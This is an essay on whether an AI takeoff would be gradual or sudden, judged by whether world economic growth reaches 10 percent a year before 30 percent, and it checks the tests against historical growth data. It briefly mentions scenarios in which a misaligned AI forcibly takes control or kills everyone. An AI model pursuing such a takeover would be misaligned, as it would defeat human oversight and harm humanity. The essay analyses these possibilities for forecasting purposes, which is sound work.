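# Gradual or Sudden AI Takeoff: Will the World Economy Grow 10 Percent a Year Before It Grows 30 Percent?

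## What is a takeoff, and why measure it by economic growth?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from a modest influence on the world to a dominant one. Most people who use the term expect AI to match and then surpass humans at intellectual work, but they disagree about how abruptly the rest of the world would feel the effects. Some expect AI to add a little to economic growth, then a lot, then more than any country has ever seen. Others expect the economy to look fairly ordinary until very late and then change almost at once.

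Growth rates make that disagreement testable. World output now grows by about 3 percent a year. Under the 10-before-30 test, an AI takeoff that raised growth to 30 percent would count as gradual if an earlier year had growth of at least 10 percent, and as sudden if none did.

### Output, real growth and doubling time

Gross world product (GWP) is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year, the global equivalent of a country's gross domestic product (GDP). Tom Davidson's report for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), gives two ways to calculate it. One can multiply the world's population by average income, or add up all the goods and services people buy, weighting each by its value. The results roughly agree because what one person spends becomes someone else's income. GWP can double because the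 population doubles, because average income doubles, or through a mix of the two. In practice, growth has come from both.

Growth here means real growth, which is growth adjusted for changes in prices. If every price doubled overnight while farms and factories produced the same amount as before, total spending would double but real growth would be zero.

The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* projected real world growth of 3.0 percent for 2026 and 3.4 percent for 2027. The IMF's estimate for 2025, the last complete year, was 3.4 percent, according to Xinhua's April report *IMF lowers global growth forecast for 2026 to 3.1 pct* (2026). The rate usually moves little. Xinhua reported that the IMF had just cut its 2026 forecast to 3.1 percent, and that the forecast would have been 3.4 percent without the war in the Middle East. A war that disrupted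 the world economy therefore lowered the forecast by about 0.3 percentage points, while growth of 10 percent would be more than six points above the 2025 rate.

Because growth compounds, people in this debate often talk in doubling times instead of percentages. The doubling time is how long output takes to double at a steady growth rate. For a yearly growth rate *g*, written as a fraction, it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. Output doubles in about 23 years at 3 percent growth, a little over 7 years at 10 percent, and about 2.6 years at 30 percent.

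### Explosive growth and transformative AI

Economists and forecasters call GWP growth above 30 percent a year explosive growth. That is about ten times the present rate, which Davidson's Open Philanthropy post illustrates with historical examples. Britain and the United States took from about 1880 to 1950 to electrify their factories and homes; at ten times the speed, that would have taken 7 years. The first commercial mobile phone went on sale in 1983 for about $10,000 and had half an hour of talk time. By 2021 about 3.5 billion people used smartphones, a change that would have taken 4 years at ten times the speed. The tenfold speedup is an average across the economy, and some fields (Davidson's example is fundamental physics) might not speed up at all. He also warns that explosive growth would not necessarily be good for people or the planet.

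"Transformative AI" is usually defined by its effects. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, trace the term to Holden Karnofsky, who used it in 2016 for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's who wrote an influential forecast of when such AI would arrive, defined it numerically as AI that drives GWP growth to roughly 20–30 percent a year. That is close to a tenfold acceleration, and the top of the range is the threshold for explosive growth.

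The overlap explains why the 10-before-30 test is interesting. Transformative AI would show up in the statistics as growth of roughly 30 percent a year. Growth of 10 percent, about three times the present rate, would be very surprising but well short of that. Asking whether 10 percent comes first is therefore close to asking whether AI will visibly remake the economy before transformative AI exists.

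Economists who doubt that a takeoff could be fast tend to compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies. These are technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computing, that spread across most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Such technologies can take a very long time to raise productivity. Sarma and colleagues recount that electricity raised productivity across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories first adopted it. They also point out that software spreads faster, and that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. But signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller change than rebuilding a factory around electric motors, so it is unclear how much the comparison supports either side.

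### Clock time or output?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition of takeoff speed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He measures the time it takes AI to go from human level to superintelligence, meaning it greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field. Sarma and colleagues summarize his categories as a slow takeoff lasting decades to centuries, a moderate one lasting months to years, and a fast one lasting minutes to days.

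Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a different criterion in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". Takeoff is slow, in his sense, if world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within a single year. This doubling test concerns the order in which the two growth rates appear, not how long AI takes to go from human-level to superintelligent.

So the same future can get different labels. Suppose AI systems help the world economy double over four years, and then one laboratory goes from human-level AI to superintelligence in eight months. Under Bostrom's definitions, this is a moderate takeoff, and under Christiano's it is a slow one. Suppose instead that the economy grows at 3 percent a year while a laboratory spends five years going from human-level AI to superintelligence without selling anything. The laboratory then releases the result, and output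 doubles in a year. This takeoff is still moderate under Bostrom's definitions, but it is fast under Christiano's.

Christiano moved the question because he thought people mostly agreed about what a superintelligent AI could do once it existed, but disagreed about the world just before it. Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the sudden view, went through the essay line by line in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), an exchange that preserves the key passages. There Christiano describes the sudden scenario as one in which growth goes from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without stopping at 30. Yudkowsky did not accept this as a description of his view. His central expectation was that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead". On that view, nobody would ever record a year of enormous growth, because everyone would already be dead.

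This is awkward for any test based on output. Such a test can't describe the end itself in terms that Yudkowsky would accept, but it can still distinguish the two camps in the years before the end, because only the gradual camp expects a stretch of growth far above anything on record.

### Why "slow takeoff" misleads

Christiano's "slow takeoff" would leave much less time than the name suggests to most people. A world economy that doubles in four years is growing by about 19 percent a year, which no living person has experienced at world scale. He argues that AI would have "a larger impact on the world, sooner" in the slow scenario, because weaker systems would already be remaking industries while, in the sudden scenario, life would carry on much as usual.

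*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares a gradual takeoff to the face of Mount Everest. Each point on the face is barely higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, but the face is still dangerously steep. The essay discusses a forecast of the kind people had been calling "slow". In Davidson's model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human work, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of it, and significantly superhuman systems follow within another year.

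AI's impact comes sooner in the gradual scenario if superintelligence arrives on the same date in both. If that date is 2040, for example, AI will have changed the world more by 2036 in the gradual scenario than in the sudden one. But Yudkowsky objected that the two camps don't agree on the date, and he called Christiano's phrasing disingenuous for that reason. People with gradual views have usually expected AI's large effects at a later date than people with sudden views.

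There is also a causal argument running the other way. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), the source of the three-year estimate, holds fixed how much computation it takes to train an AI that can do all cognitive work. A gradual takeoff then brings that AI forward, because useful earlier systems speed up the research. I find no contradiction here

In Davidson's model, a gradual takeoff can shorten the wait, even if people who expect gradual takeoffs tend to expect a longer one.

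The word "slow" has confused even specialists. In the LessWrong post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, the author admits to having long taken "slow" to mean more calendar time. The author worries more that policymakers who hear "slow" will confuse smoothness with timelines and plan badly. The post suggests "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", and "gradual" and "sudden" make the same distinction.

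### When, how capable, how much output

People often confuse three separate questions: when transformative AI will arrive, how fast AI's abilities will improve, and how fast world output will grow.

The date of a takeoff is the easiest thing to separate from its speed. Someone can expect transformative AI within five years and still think growth will pass through 10 percent a year before reaching 30 percent, or expect it in fifty years and think growth will jump straight to 30 percent.

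In his report, Davidson distinguishes a capability takeoff, which concerns what AI can do, from an impact takeoff, which concerns its effects outside the laboratory. He measures the capability takeoff mainly by the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020. One possible starting point for the impact takeoff is when AI adds about $5 trillion a year to world output.

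A rapid rise in capability makes a rapid rise in output more likely, but Davidson describes ways the two could diverge in either direction. Regulation and safety concerns might keep very capable systems out of most workplaces. If those barriers came down over decades, output would climb gradually even after a sudden rise in capability. If they held until a misaligned AI, one pursuing goals its makers never intended, forcibly took control, capability could have risen gradually for years with almost no effect on measured growth.

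Physical limits can also separate them. A house needs timber and concrete no matter how many brilliant architects are available. In the growth model Davidson uses, even unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold if technology and the stock of machines and buildings stay fixed.

Davidson sees value in measuring takeoff by GDP because it tracks several things people care about, including military power, technological progress and the total productive capacity of civilisation. He also expects growth to hold level or slow down without advanced AI or some comparable breakthrough, so a large acceleration with no other obvious cause would point to AI. His measures of capability are harder to apply, since nobody can directly observe what share of all cognitive tasks AI could automate. But he concedes that GDP growth may accelerate only long after dangerous capabilities exist, so he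 puts more weight on capability in his own forecasts.

### What depends on the answer

The most obvious difference is that a gradual takeoff would give more warning. Governments could not miss a few years of 10 percent growth, so they would know that something very large was under way before the most powerful systems existed. In a sudden takeoff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the conventional view might still be that transformative AI was thirty years away when it arrived.

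A gradual takeoff would also let researchers practise on AI systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. Davidson expects safety work on such systems to be especially useful. The essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* goes further and argues for accepting less time before takeoff in exchange for more time during it, because a year during takeoff is more useful.

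The speed of takeoff also affects who is in charge. If takeoff is sudden, whoever builds the first such system may gain an overwhelming lead. If it is gradual, AI has time to spread, and the outcome depends on many companies and governments competing in a world that weaker AI has already changed. A gradual takeoff is less like a coup, but the Astral Codex Ten essay notes that it also leaves no single point from which anyone could control the outcome. The essay therefore advises people who expect a more gradual takeoff to worry less about settling every technical detail in advance and to invest more in the ability to influence governments and firms.

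Warning helps only if people act on it, and Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts they would. In the 2021 exchange, he gave the example of Covid, when rich countries secured vaccines for themselves and then did not rush to build more factories. His argument weakens the case for taking comfort in a gradual takeoff, but it doesn't show that a gradual takeoff would be as hard to prepare for as a sudden one.

### Outside and inside views

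Nobody has observed an AI takeoff, so forecasters argue about it either from how similar cases turned out (the outside view) or from how this particular case works (the inside view).

The outside view requires deciding which past cases are similar to AI, and Christiano and Yudkowsky each choose reasonable cases that support the view they already favoured. In Astral Codex Ten's account, Christiano prefers comparisons such as the industrial revolution, computers, ships and chess programs, which improved along fairly regular curves. Yudkowsky prefers the atomic bomb, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the evolution of humans from apes, where crossing a threshold turned something that barely mattered into something that changed the world.

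Yudkowsky reasons from the mechanism of AI progress. AI can help design better AI, while steam engines and ships could never help design their successors, so he sees little reason for the old growth curves to hold. Christiano accepts this mechanism but argues that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, and should already speed up progress.

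## What exactly does the 10-before-30 test say?

A takeoff passes the 10-before-30 test if gross world product grows by at least 10 percent in some calendar year before the first calendar year in which it grows by at least 30 percent. A single year of 35 percent growth can't count as both. The takeoff is therefore gradual if growth is below 30 percent in the first year that it reaches 10 percent, and sudden if it is 30 percent or more.

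Suppose growth has never been above 6 percent and then reaches 14 percent. The takeoff will then pass the test whether a 30 percent year follows one year later or forty years later.

The upper threshold, 30 percent, is the top of the range that Cotra uses to define transformative AI. The lower threshold is more arbitrary. Growth won't reach 10 percent in an ordinary good year, but 8 or 12 percent would have worked nearly as well. The French AI safety centre CeSIA explains slow takeoff by saying that GDP might grow 10 to 30 percent a year before accelerating further.

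### The doubling test

The 10-before-30 test is similar to the doubling test that Christiano (2018) proposed in *Takeoff speeds*, but it uses annual growth rates. As quoted by the research group AI Impacts, Christiano predicts that the world economy will finish doubling in size over some four-year "interval" before it first doubles within a single year. He similarly predicts "an 8 year doubling before a 2 year doubling, etc."

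Doubling times convert to annual rates as follows, if growth is steady.

| Time for output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 8 years | 9.1 percent |
| 7.3 years | 10 percent |
| 4 years | 18.9 percent |
| 2.6 years | 30 percent |
| 2 years | 41 percent |
| 1 year | 100 percent |

Christiano's main version is thus roughly a "19-before-100" test, and the version in brackets is roughly "9-before-41". The 10-before-30 test is closer to the bracketed one, and it covers an earlier and narrower part of the takeoff than his main version does.

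The essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* restates the criterion so that the four-year doubling must end before the first one-year doubling starts. I use that reading below because almost every takeoff would pass if the two periods could overlap. Any year in which output doubles is also the last year of a four-year period in which output at least doubled, unless the economy shrank over the other three years.

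### Four paths through both tests

Each row gives world growth in successive years, in percent.

| Growth path | 10-before-30 test | Doubling test |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 6, 10, 17, 30, 50, 100 | passes | passes |
| 3, 5, 12, 32, 100 | passes | fails |
| 3, 35, 35, 35, 100 | fails | passes |
| 3, 3, 4, 100 | fails | fails |

The first path has a year of 10 percent growth two years before its first year of 30 percent growth. It also passes the doubling test, because output grows 2.5-fold from the fourth year through the seventh and doesn't double within a single year until the eighth. The last path is a purely sudden takeoff, in which output rises only about 10 percent over three years and then doubles.

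The two tests give different results for the middle two paths. The path that runs 3, 5, 12, 32, 100 passes the 10-before-30 test because of its year of 12 percent growth. But it fails the doubling test, because the first four years multiply output by only 1.03 × 1.05 × 1.12 × 1.32, or about 1.6, so no four-year doubling is complete when the one-year doubling begins. Most people living through this would call it abrupt, since growth would go from 5 percent, which would look like a very good year, to 100 percent three years later.

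In the path 3, 35, 35, 35, 100, growth jumps from 3 to 35 percent, so the path fails the 10-before-30 test. Growth then stays at 35 percent for three years, which raises output to about 2.5 times its starting level before the one-year doubling begins. People would get no warning of the first jump, but three years of highly unusual growth would give them time to prepare for the second.

The 10-before-30 test is about how growth first leaves the normal range, while the doubling test is about how much growth accumulates before the most extreme phase, so neither is a stricter version of the other.

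Christiano's bracketed version, with doublings of eight and two years, gives the same results as his main version on all four paths, if we use calendar years and assume 3 percent growth before each path begins. The first path only just passes, with output rising by a factor of 2.02 over the eight years ending with the path's sixth year.

Output can double in four years even if nearly all the growth comes in the fourth. For example, if annual growth is 3, 3, 3, 90 and 100 percent, output multiplies by about 2.08 over the first four years, so this path passes the doubling test. It fails the 10-before-30 test because growth jumps straight from 3 percent to 90 percent.

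### Smooth curves and annual data

If the growth rate rises smoothly from 3 percent to 30, it has to pass through 10 on the way, but it may do so very quickly. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky gives the example of the first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction. He grants that an almost critical pile existed beforehand, but only an hour beforehand. The 10-before-30 test therefore depends on whether growth stays between the two thresholds long enough for annual data to show it.

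How long growth stays between 10 and 30 percent depends on how fast the growth rate itself is rising. If the rate multiplies by *k* every year, it takes ln 3 / ln *k* years to go from 10 percent to 30. If it doubles every year, as in the path 3, 6, 12, 24, 48, growth stays in the range for about 1.6 years. If it triples every year, growth stays there for one year. Because 30 is three times 10, a positive growth rate can skip the range only if it more than triples from one year to the next.

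The reverse doesn't hold, since a path can pass even if growth more than triples. The path 3, 29, 300 passes because 29 is just below the upper threshold, while the much smoother path 3, 9, 30 fails. Any test with fixed thresholds will have cases like this, so a narrow pass or fail deserves little weight.

A takeoff with a one-year gap also passes the test and counts as gradual. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) contains such a scenario, based on the forecasts of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Growth rises to 15 percent in 2027 and to 30 percent from 2028 onwards. Statisticians could not publish a full-year figure for 2027 until 2028, when growth would already be 30 percent. Quarterly figures and company accounts would give some earlier notice, but a government that waited for official full-year figures to show growth of at least 10 percent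 would get almost no benefit from the takeoff being gradual.

Annual data can even make a sudden jump look gradual. Suppose output grows at 3 percent a year until the end of June, and at 100 percent a year from 1 July. Annual growth figures normally compare one year's total output with the previous year's. Because growth was still 3 percent for the first half of the year, the recorded figure would be about 13 percent, followed by about 87 percent the year after. The overnight jump would therefore pass the 10-before-30 test. If the same jump came on 1 January, the first year's figure would be about 46 percent and the takeoff would fail the test.

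It seems bad for the test's result to depend on the month in which the jump happens. One fix is to compare each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, and to require a full twelve months of at least 10 percent growth that end before the first twelve months of at least 30 percent growth begin. The jump then fails the test whether it comes in January or July. Christiano's wording already allows for this, since he writes of an "interval", which can start in any month.

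### Rebounds

An economy that shrinks in a war or pandemic can grow very fast as it recovers, without any new technology. If output falls from 100 to 80 and then rises to 92 the next year, growth that year is 15 percent. Read literally, the test would then be settled in favour of a gradual takeoff, even though AI had nothing to do with the growth. If output instead falls from 100 to 75 and returns to 100 in a single year, growth is 33 percent, and the test would wrongly indicate a sudden takeoff.

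The question *Will the world economy grow by more than 30% in a single year before 2043?* on the prediction market Manifold excludes these cases by requiring inflation-adjusted output to exceed 130 percent of its peak in all preceding years. Recovering lost output therefore doesn't count toward the threshold. The same rule works for 10 percent growth if output must exceed 110 percent of the previous peak.

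This slightly undercounts real acceleration that follows a recession. If output falls from 100 to 90 and AI then raises it to 108, the economy has grown by 20 percent in a year but is only 8 percent above its old peak. That seems acceptable, because the fast growth would have to continue for only one more year to be counted.

Another option is to average over a longer period. Metaculus' *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%?* (2020), a question on a forecasting site, uses a decade, which would normally contain both the slump and the recovery. But a ten-year average reacts too slowly to show which growth rate came first. Nine years at 3 percent and one at 33 percent average exactly 6 percent, so a sudden takeoff could be over before the average passed 6 percent.

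### When the test never resolves

If growth rose to 12 percent and stayed there, the economy would have a year of at least 10 percent growth but never one of 30 percent. Whether this counts as a pass depends on the test's wording. If the test is a claim about the path to 30 percent growth, it would never be resolved. Forecasters on Metaculus have put the highest growth rate of the century at 11.3 percent, which would lead to this situation.

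The doubling test would stay unresolved too, since output takes about six years to double at 12 percent. At a permanent 25 percent, output doubles in a little over three years, so Christiano's four-year doubling would occur, but the 10-before-30 test would remain unresolved because growth would not have reached 30 percent.

Growth might also never reach 10 percent. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* includes a scenario, based on a Goldman Sachs estimate of the effect of widespread AI adoption, in which growth is only 2.74 percent a year. By this measure, a person who expects that future expects no takeoff, gradual or sudden.

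A deadline makes a question easier to score but harder to interpret. Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2018) poses the doubling test to forecasters and is scheduled to resolve in 2050. If neither doubling has happened by then, a "no" would not distinguish people who expected a sudden takeoff from people who expected none. It is cleaner to ask first whether growth will ever reach 30 percent, and then to ask about the order assuming it does.

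Transformative AI could also exist without raising economic growth. In Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Cotra says she means systems that *would* raise growth tenfold if their makers sold them freely wherever they were profitable. The makers might instead use them for military advantage. The systems would then meet her definition even if world output grew at 3 percent, below both thresholds in the 10-before-30 test. Sarma and colleagues describe a related case, in which AI speeds up AI research inside the laboratories before anyone deploys the results widely.

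How much this matters depends partly on how much revenue AI earns before transformative AI arrives. In the discussion of *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, one commenter thinks a pass on the doubling test is very likely if that revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars, but is much less sure if it reaches only tens or hundreds of billions.

Finally, civilisation might end first, as Yudkowsky expects. If an AI that consumes the solar system within days counts as a one-year doubling of world output under the doubling test, he is confident that no four-year doubling will come before it. Without such a convention, his forecast neither passes nor fails, although he expects a takeoff about as sudden as possible. Anyone who uses the 10-before-30 test to compare forecasts should say in advance how to score extinction.

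### The world or a single country

A world average can hide a jump in the country where the takeoff begins. Suppose one country produces a quarter of world output and its growth jumps from 3 percent to 35 percent in a year, while growth elsewhere stays at 3 percent. World growth that year is 11 percent. If the technology then spreads and world growth rises above 30 percent, the world passes the 10-before-30 test even though the leading country failed it.

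The result can also depend on how statisticians combine countries' output. They can convert it at market exchange rates or adjust it for differences in local prices, and a country's share of the world total may differ a good deal between the two methods. If the price adjustment cut the leading country's share from 25 percent to 15, the same boom would produce world growth of about 8 percent, and the world would not yet have had a year of 10 percent growth.

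In the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, one participant agrees that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, because growth will presumably accelerate there first. This seems right for early warning. World output measures how quickly the change reaches most of humanity.

A single-country test can't use just any country, though, because poor countries can grow very fast by adopting technology that already exists elsewhere. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth, mentions the catch-up growth of the Asian tigers and notes that growth has sometimes reached double digits without a sudden influx of intelligence into the economy. Such a country would have passed the 10 percent mark long before AI mattered.

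The country at the technological frontier can't grow by catching up with more advanced economies. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* reports that trend growth in GDP per person in the frontier economy has never exceeded 3 percent a year. Because this figure is a per-person trend, it doesn't rule out a single year of fast total growth, especially after a slump. But if the frontier economy rose 10 percent above its previous peak in a year, AI would be a much more plausible cause than it would be for the same growth rate in a poor country, which could be catching up.

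## Has the world economy ever skipped a stage of growth?

World output has not grown by 10 percent in any year on record. The fastest year in the data behind Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) was 1964, at about 7.3 percent. Those data are annual only from 1950, so a fast rebound after an earlier war could be missing, but nothing suggests sustained growth near 10 percent.

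Past accelerations happened at growth rates far below those in the 10-before-30 test, so we can use them to test only the ratio between the two thresholds, not the thresholds themselves. Going from 10 to 30 percent growth cuts the doubling time by a factor of about 2.8. For past accelerations, we can check whether the economy passed through intermediate doubling times or skipped them.

### Looking for skipped doublings

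AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applies Christiano's doubling test to the whole historical record. The researchers measured how many years, n, output took to double from each date, then checked whether an earlier doubling had taken 4n years or less and finished before the n-year doubling began. A 50-year doubling, for example, passes the test only if an earlier doubling took 200 years or less.

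They found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, and probably had never doubled in 24,000 years or less before that. The older exception coincides with the start of agriculture, which AI Impacts dates to around 9000 BC.

The world economy did not skip a stage of growth during the industrial revolution. The figures for world output came from Wikipedia, which took most of them from the economist J. Bradford De Long. In his preferred series, output more than doubled in the 150 years before 1800, then slightly more than doubled again between 1800 and 1850. Christiano's post *Hyperbolic growth* also uses De Long's estimates to list successive doublings since AD 0. They took roughly 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years,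 so no doubling was more than three times as fast as the one before.

The world economy came close to skipping a stage once. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before, only because it fell between 1100 and 1300. Output did double during the 1,200 years ending in 1200.

Passing this check doesn't mean people at the time had a clear warning, even if an intermediate stage is easy to see in a table made centuries later. In the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, one participant suggests an observer could have dismissed the growth before 1700 as catch-up and noise.

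### How good are the early figures?

The two exceptions rest on very few numbers. These are the relevant ones from De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), with output in billions of 1990 dollars.

| Year | Population (millions) | Output, preferred series | Output, constant income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 8000 BC | 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
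| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 3000 BC | 14 | 1.59 | 1.60 |

AI Impacts noted in May 2020 that its spreadsheet was temporarily wrong, but De Long's preferred series gives the same two exceptions. The series with constant incomes does not quite give them, because output rises by only 74 percent between 10,000 and 4000 BC. If output then rose steadily, it would finish doubling about two centuries after 4000 BC, so the two exceptions would overlap and look more like a single long acceleration.

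The later exception would also disappear if output in 8000 BC was about 10 percent lower than estimated, at 0.385 billion dollars instead of 0.43 billion. Output would then have doubled over the 4,000 years to 4000 BC before doubling again in 1,000 years, as the rule requires. In the constant-income series, the difference would have to be 23 percent. By comparison, Roodman uses an uncertainty range of plus or minus 100 percent for population in 10,000 BC, and still uses 75 percent for AD 1.

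The population estimates agree closely, but De Long warns that this does not make them correct. Roodman adds that scholars have often copied or adjusted each other's figures. One estimate for around 5000 BC, however, is eight times the others. If it were right, the acceleration would have begun thousands of years earlier.

Output is even less certain than population. Nobody tried to estimate national income systematically until at least the 17th century, according to Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It*. De Long filled the gap by assuming that populations grow faster when people are better off. He measured that relationship from the early 19th century to about the Second World War, then used earlier population growth to infer earlier incomes. In a later introduction to the work, Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), he describes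 this kind of inference as a way to "make data up out of thin air".

Skeletons offer some support for the inference. Preindustrial men averaged about 63 inches in height, against 69 today, which suggests that most people were very poor and that total output was close to population multiplied by a subsistence income. But Roodman doubts that a relationship from the industrial era holds for the ancient world, and he notes that De Long's method shows incomes rising between AD 1 and 1000, whereas later estimates show a slight fall.

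What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) identifies only De Long's series and the one begun by the economic historian Angus Maddison as attempts at long-run world estimates using something close to best practice. Maddison's series relies on the same population sources for years before 1500.

Sparse data can mislead in both directions. A thousand-year gap between data points could hide an earlier doubling that a famine or plague reversed, in which case an apparent exception would not be one. It could also average a sudden jump with centuries of slow growth, making an abrupt change look gradual. The agricultural exceptions are therefore evidence, though weak, that growth can skip a stage. Growth does not appear to have skipped a stage during the industrial revolution, which is much better documented.

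### Reading history as one smooth curve

One summary of this record is that growth accelerates as the economy gets larger. The economist Michael Kremer made the best-known case for this in 1993, using population. He argued that more people have more ideas, which everyone can use. Better technology then feeds more people, who have more ideas in turn. Kremer calculated that the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size until 1950.

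Roodman applies a more general version to output. If *Y* is world output and *g* its growth rate, the basic relationship is

*g* = *aY^B*

where *a* and *B* are constants. If *B* is zero, growth is constant. If it is positive, growth speeds up as output rises, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. This is called hyperbolic growth.

The equation gives the time between any two growth rates. Differentiating it gives d*g*/d*t* = *aBY*^(*B* − 1) × d*Y*/d*t*. Output rises by *gY* per year, so this simplifies to d*g*/d*t* = *Bg*². The time to go from *g*₁ to *g*₂ is therefore (1/*g*₁ − 1/*g*₂)/*B*. From 10 to 30 percent, it is (10 − 3.3)/*B*, or about 6.7/*B* years. (Strictly, *g* is a continuous rate and the thresholds are annual ones, but converting them changes the answer by less than 1 percent.)

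Roodman's preferred estimate of *B* is 0.552, with a standard error of 0.049. That gives about 12 years between 10 and 30 percent growth. His estimates for other versions of the data range from 0.43, which gives 16 years, to 0.63, which gives 11. Even Kremer's proportional relationship, where *B* is 1, gives nearly 7 years. Errors in the ancient figures matter less here than they did for the doubling check. When Roodman scaled all the data down or up by their assumed uncertainty, his estimate of *B* moved only to 0.49 or 0.62.

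On this reading, a takeoff would easily pass the 10-before-30 test. It would also pass the doubling test, because each doubling would take about two-thirds as long as the one before. A hyperbolic curve fails AI Impacts' check only if *B* is above 2.

But the calculation assumes that growth follows a smooth curve. If growth depends only on output, and output can't jump, then growth can't jump either. The calculation shows only how long the passage would last on such a curve.

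### Where the smooth curve fails

Roodman tested his model by fitting it to the data before a given date and then simulating later output. His version includes random shocks, so it gives a range of outcomes. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) reports that actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. The next two observations, 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th. The industrial revolution was therefore more abrupt than we would expect from smooth acceleration, even though it passes AI Impacts' check.

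By contrast, all four of his observations from 1990 onwards are low relative to the model's predictions, because growth has been slower and steadier. At the level of output in 2019, the fitted equation gives growth of about 7 percent a year, but actual growth was 2.9 percent.

Growth stopped accelerating first in the richest countries. American output per person has grown very steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7 percent a year, while population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. World growth continued to rise until the 1960s, but much of the increase came from poorer countries adopting technology that richer ones already had.

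Kremer's feedback loop may have weakened. For most of history, more output meant more people. Then richer families began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer produced as many extra people to come up with ideas. Ideas may also have become harder to find. A curve fitted to past growth can miss such a change badly. A 1960 paper by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues projected, apparently tongue in cheek, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

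In Roodman's own projection, the median date for infinite output is 2047, which he takes as a sign of instability rather than a literal forecast. Counting back from that date puts 10 percent growth around 2029 and 30 percent around 2041. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* gives a similar result, with the model putting a 50 percent probability on growth of at least 30 percent by 2043. But these dates depend on the 7 percent starting point. If growth started at its actual rate of about 3 percent, with the same *B*, it would take 42 years to reach 10 percent. The gap from 10 to 30 percent would still be 12 years.

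So the hyperbolic model is a poor guide to when growth will accelerate. Its estimate of the gap could still be useful if AI restored the old feedback loop. People could then turn extra output into more minds again, by building computers instead of raising children. Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion. But the restored loop might not have the old value of *B*. Computers can multiply much faster than people, which could shorten the gap considerably.

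### Reading history as a series of modes

The economist Robin Hanson divides the same history into distinct stages, each with its own steady growth rate. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he fits three stages to a modified version of De Long's series. Growth in each stage is more than a hundred times faster than in the one before. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it doubles every 6.3 years under industry once that stage fully takes over.

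The modes can overlap, and Hanson's formula includes a parameter for how sharply the economy switches between them. A value near zero means a long, gradual transition, and a large value means an almost immediate one. His best fit gives 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. He suggests that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, while industry and farming helped each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and industrial technology improved farms.

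This agrees with AI Impacts' result that agriculture skipped a stage and industry didn't, but both analyses rely on De Long's figures, so neither independently confirms the other.

Hanson's model fits history more closely than a simple hyperbola. Its average error is 1.7 percent, against 10 percent for the best hyperbolic curve he tried, which reached infinity in 2004. But his model has more adjustable parameters, so some improvement was inevitable. Roodman's difficulty fitting 19th-century growth is better evidence than this closer fit that growth accelerates in episodes.

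However, the model has made bad predictions of its own. In Hanson's preferred version, the industrial mode becomes as important as the farming mode in 2020. His formula implies growth of about 5.7 percent that year and a long-run rate of 11.6 percent a year, which would pass the 10 percent threshold without AI. Actual growth is still around 3 percent. One reason for the error may be that Hanson's estimates include an adjustment for new kinds of goods from De Long's preferred series. The adjustment multiplies growth since 1800 by an extra factor of four, which adds about 0.7 percentage points a year on average.

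### What would a new mode look like?

If the next economic mode speeds up growth by the same factor as earlier transitions did, output would double every one to three weeks. Hanson is less sure about when this would happen. If the industrial era lasted for as many doublings as the farming or hunting eras, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates from 2067 to 2120. These forecasts extrapolate from only two transitions and a comparison with the growth of animal brains, so neither the speed nor the date deserves much confidence.

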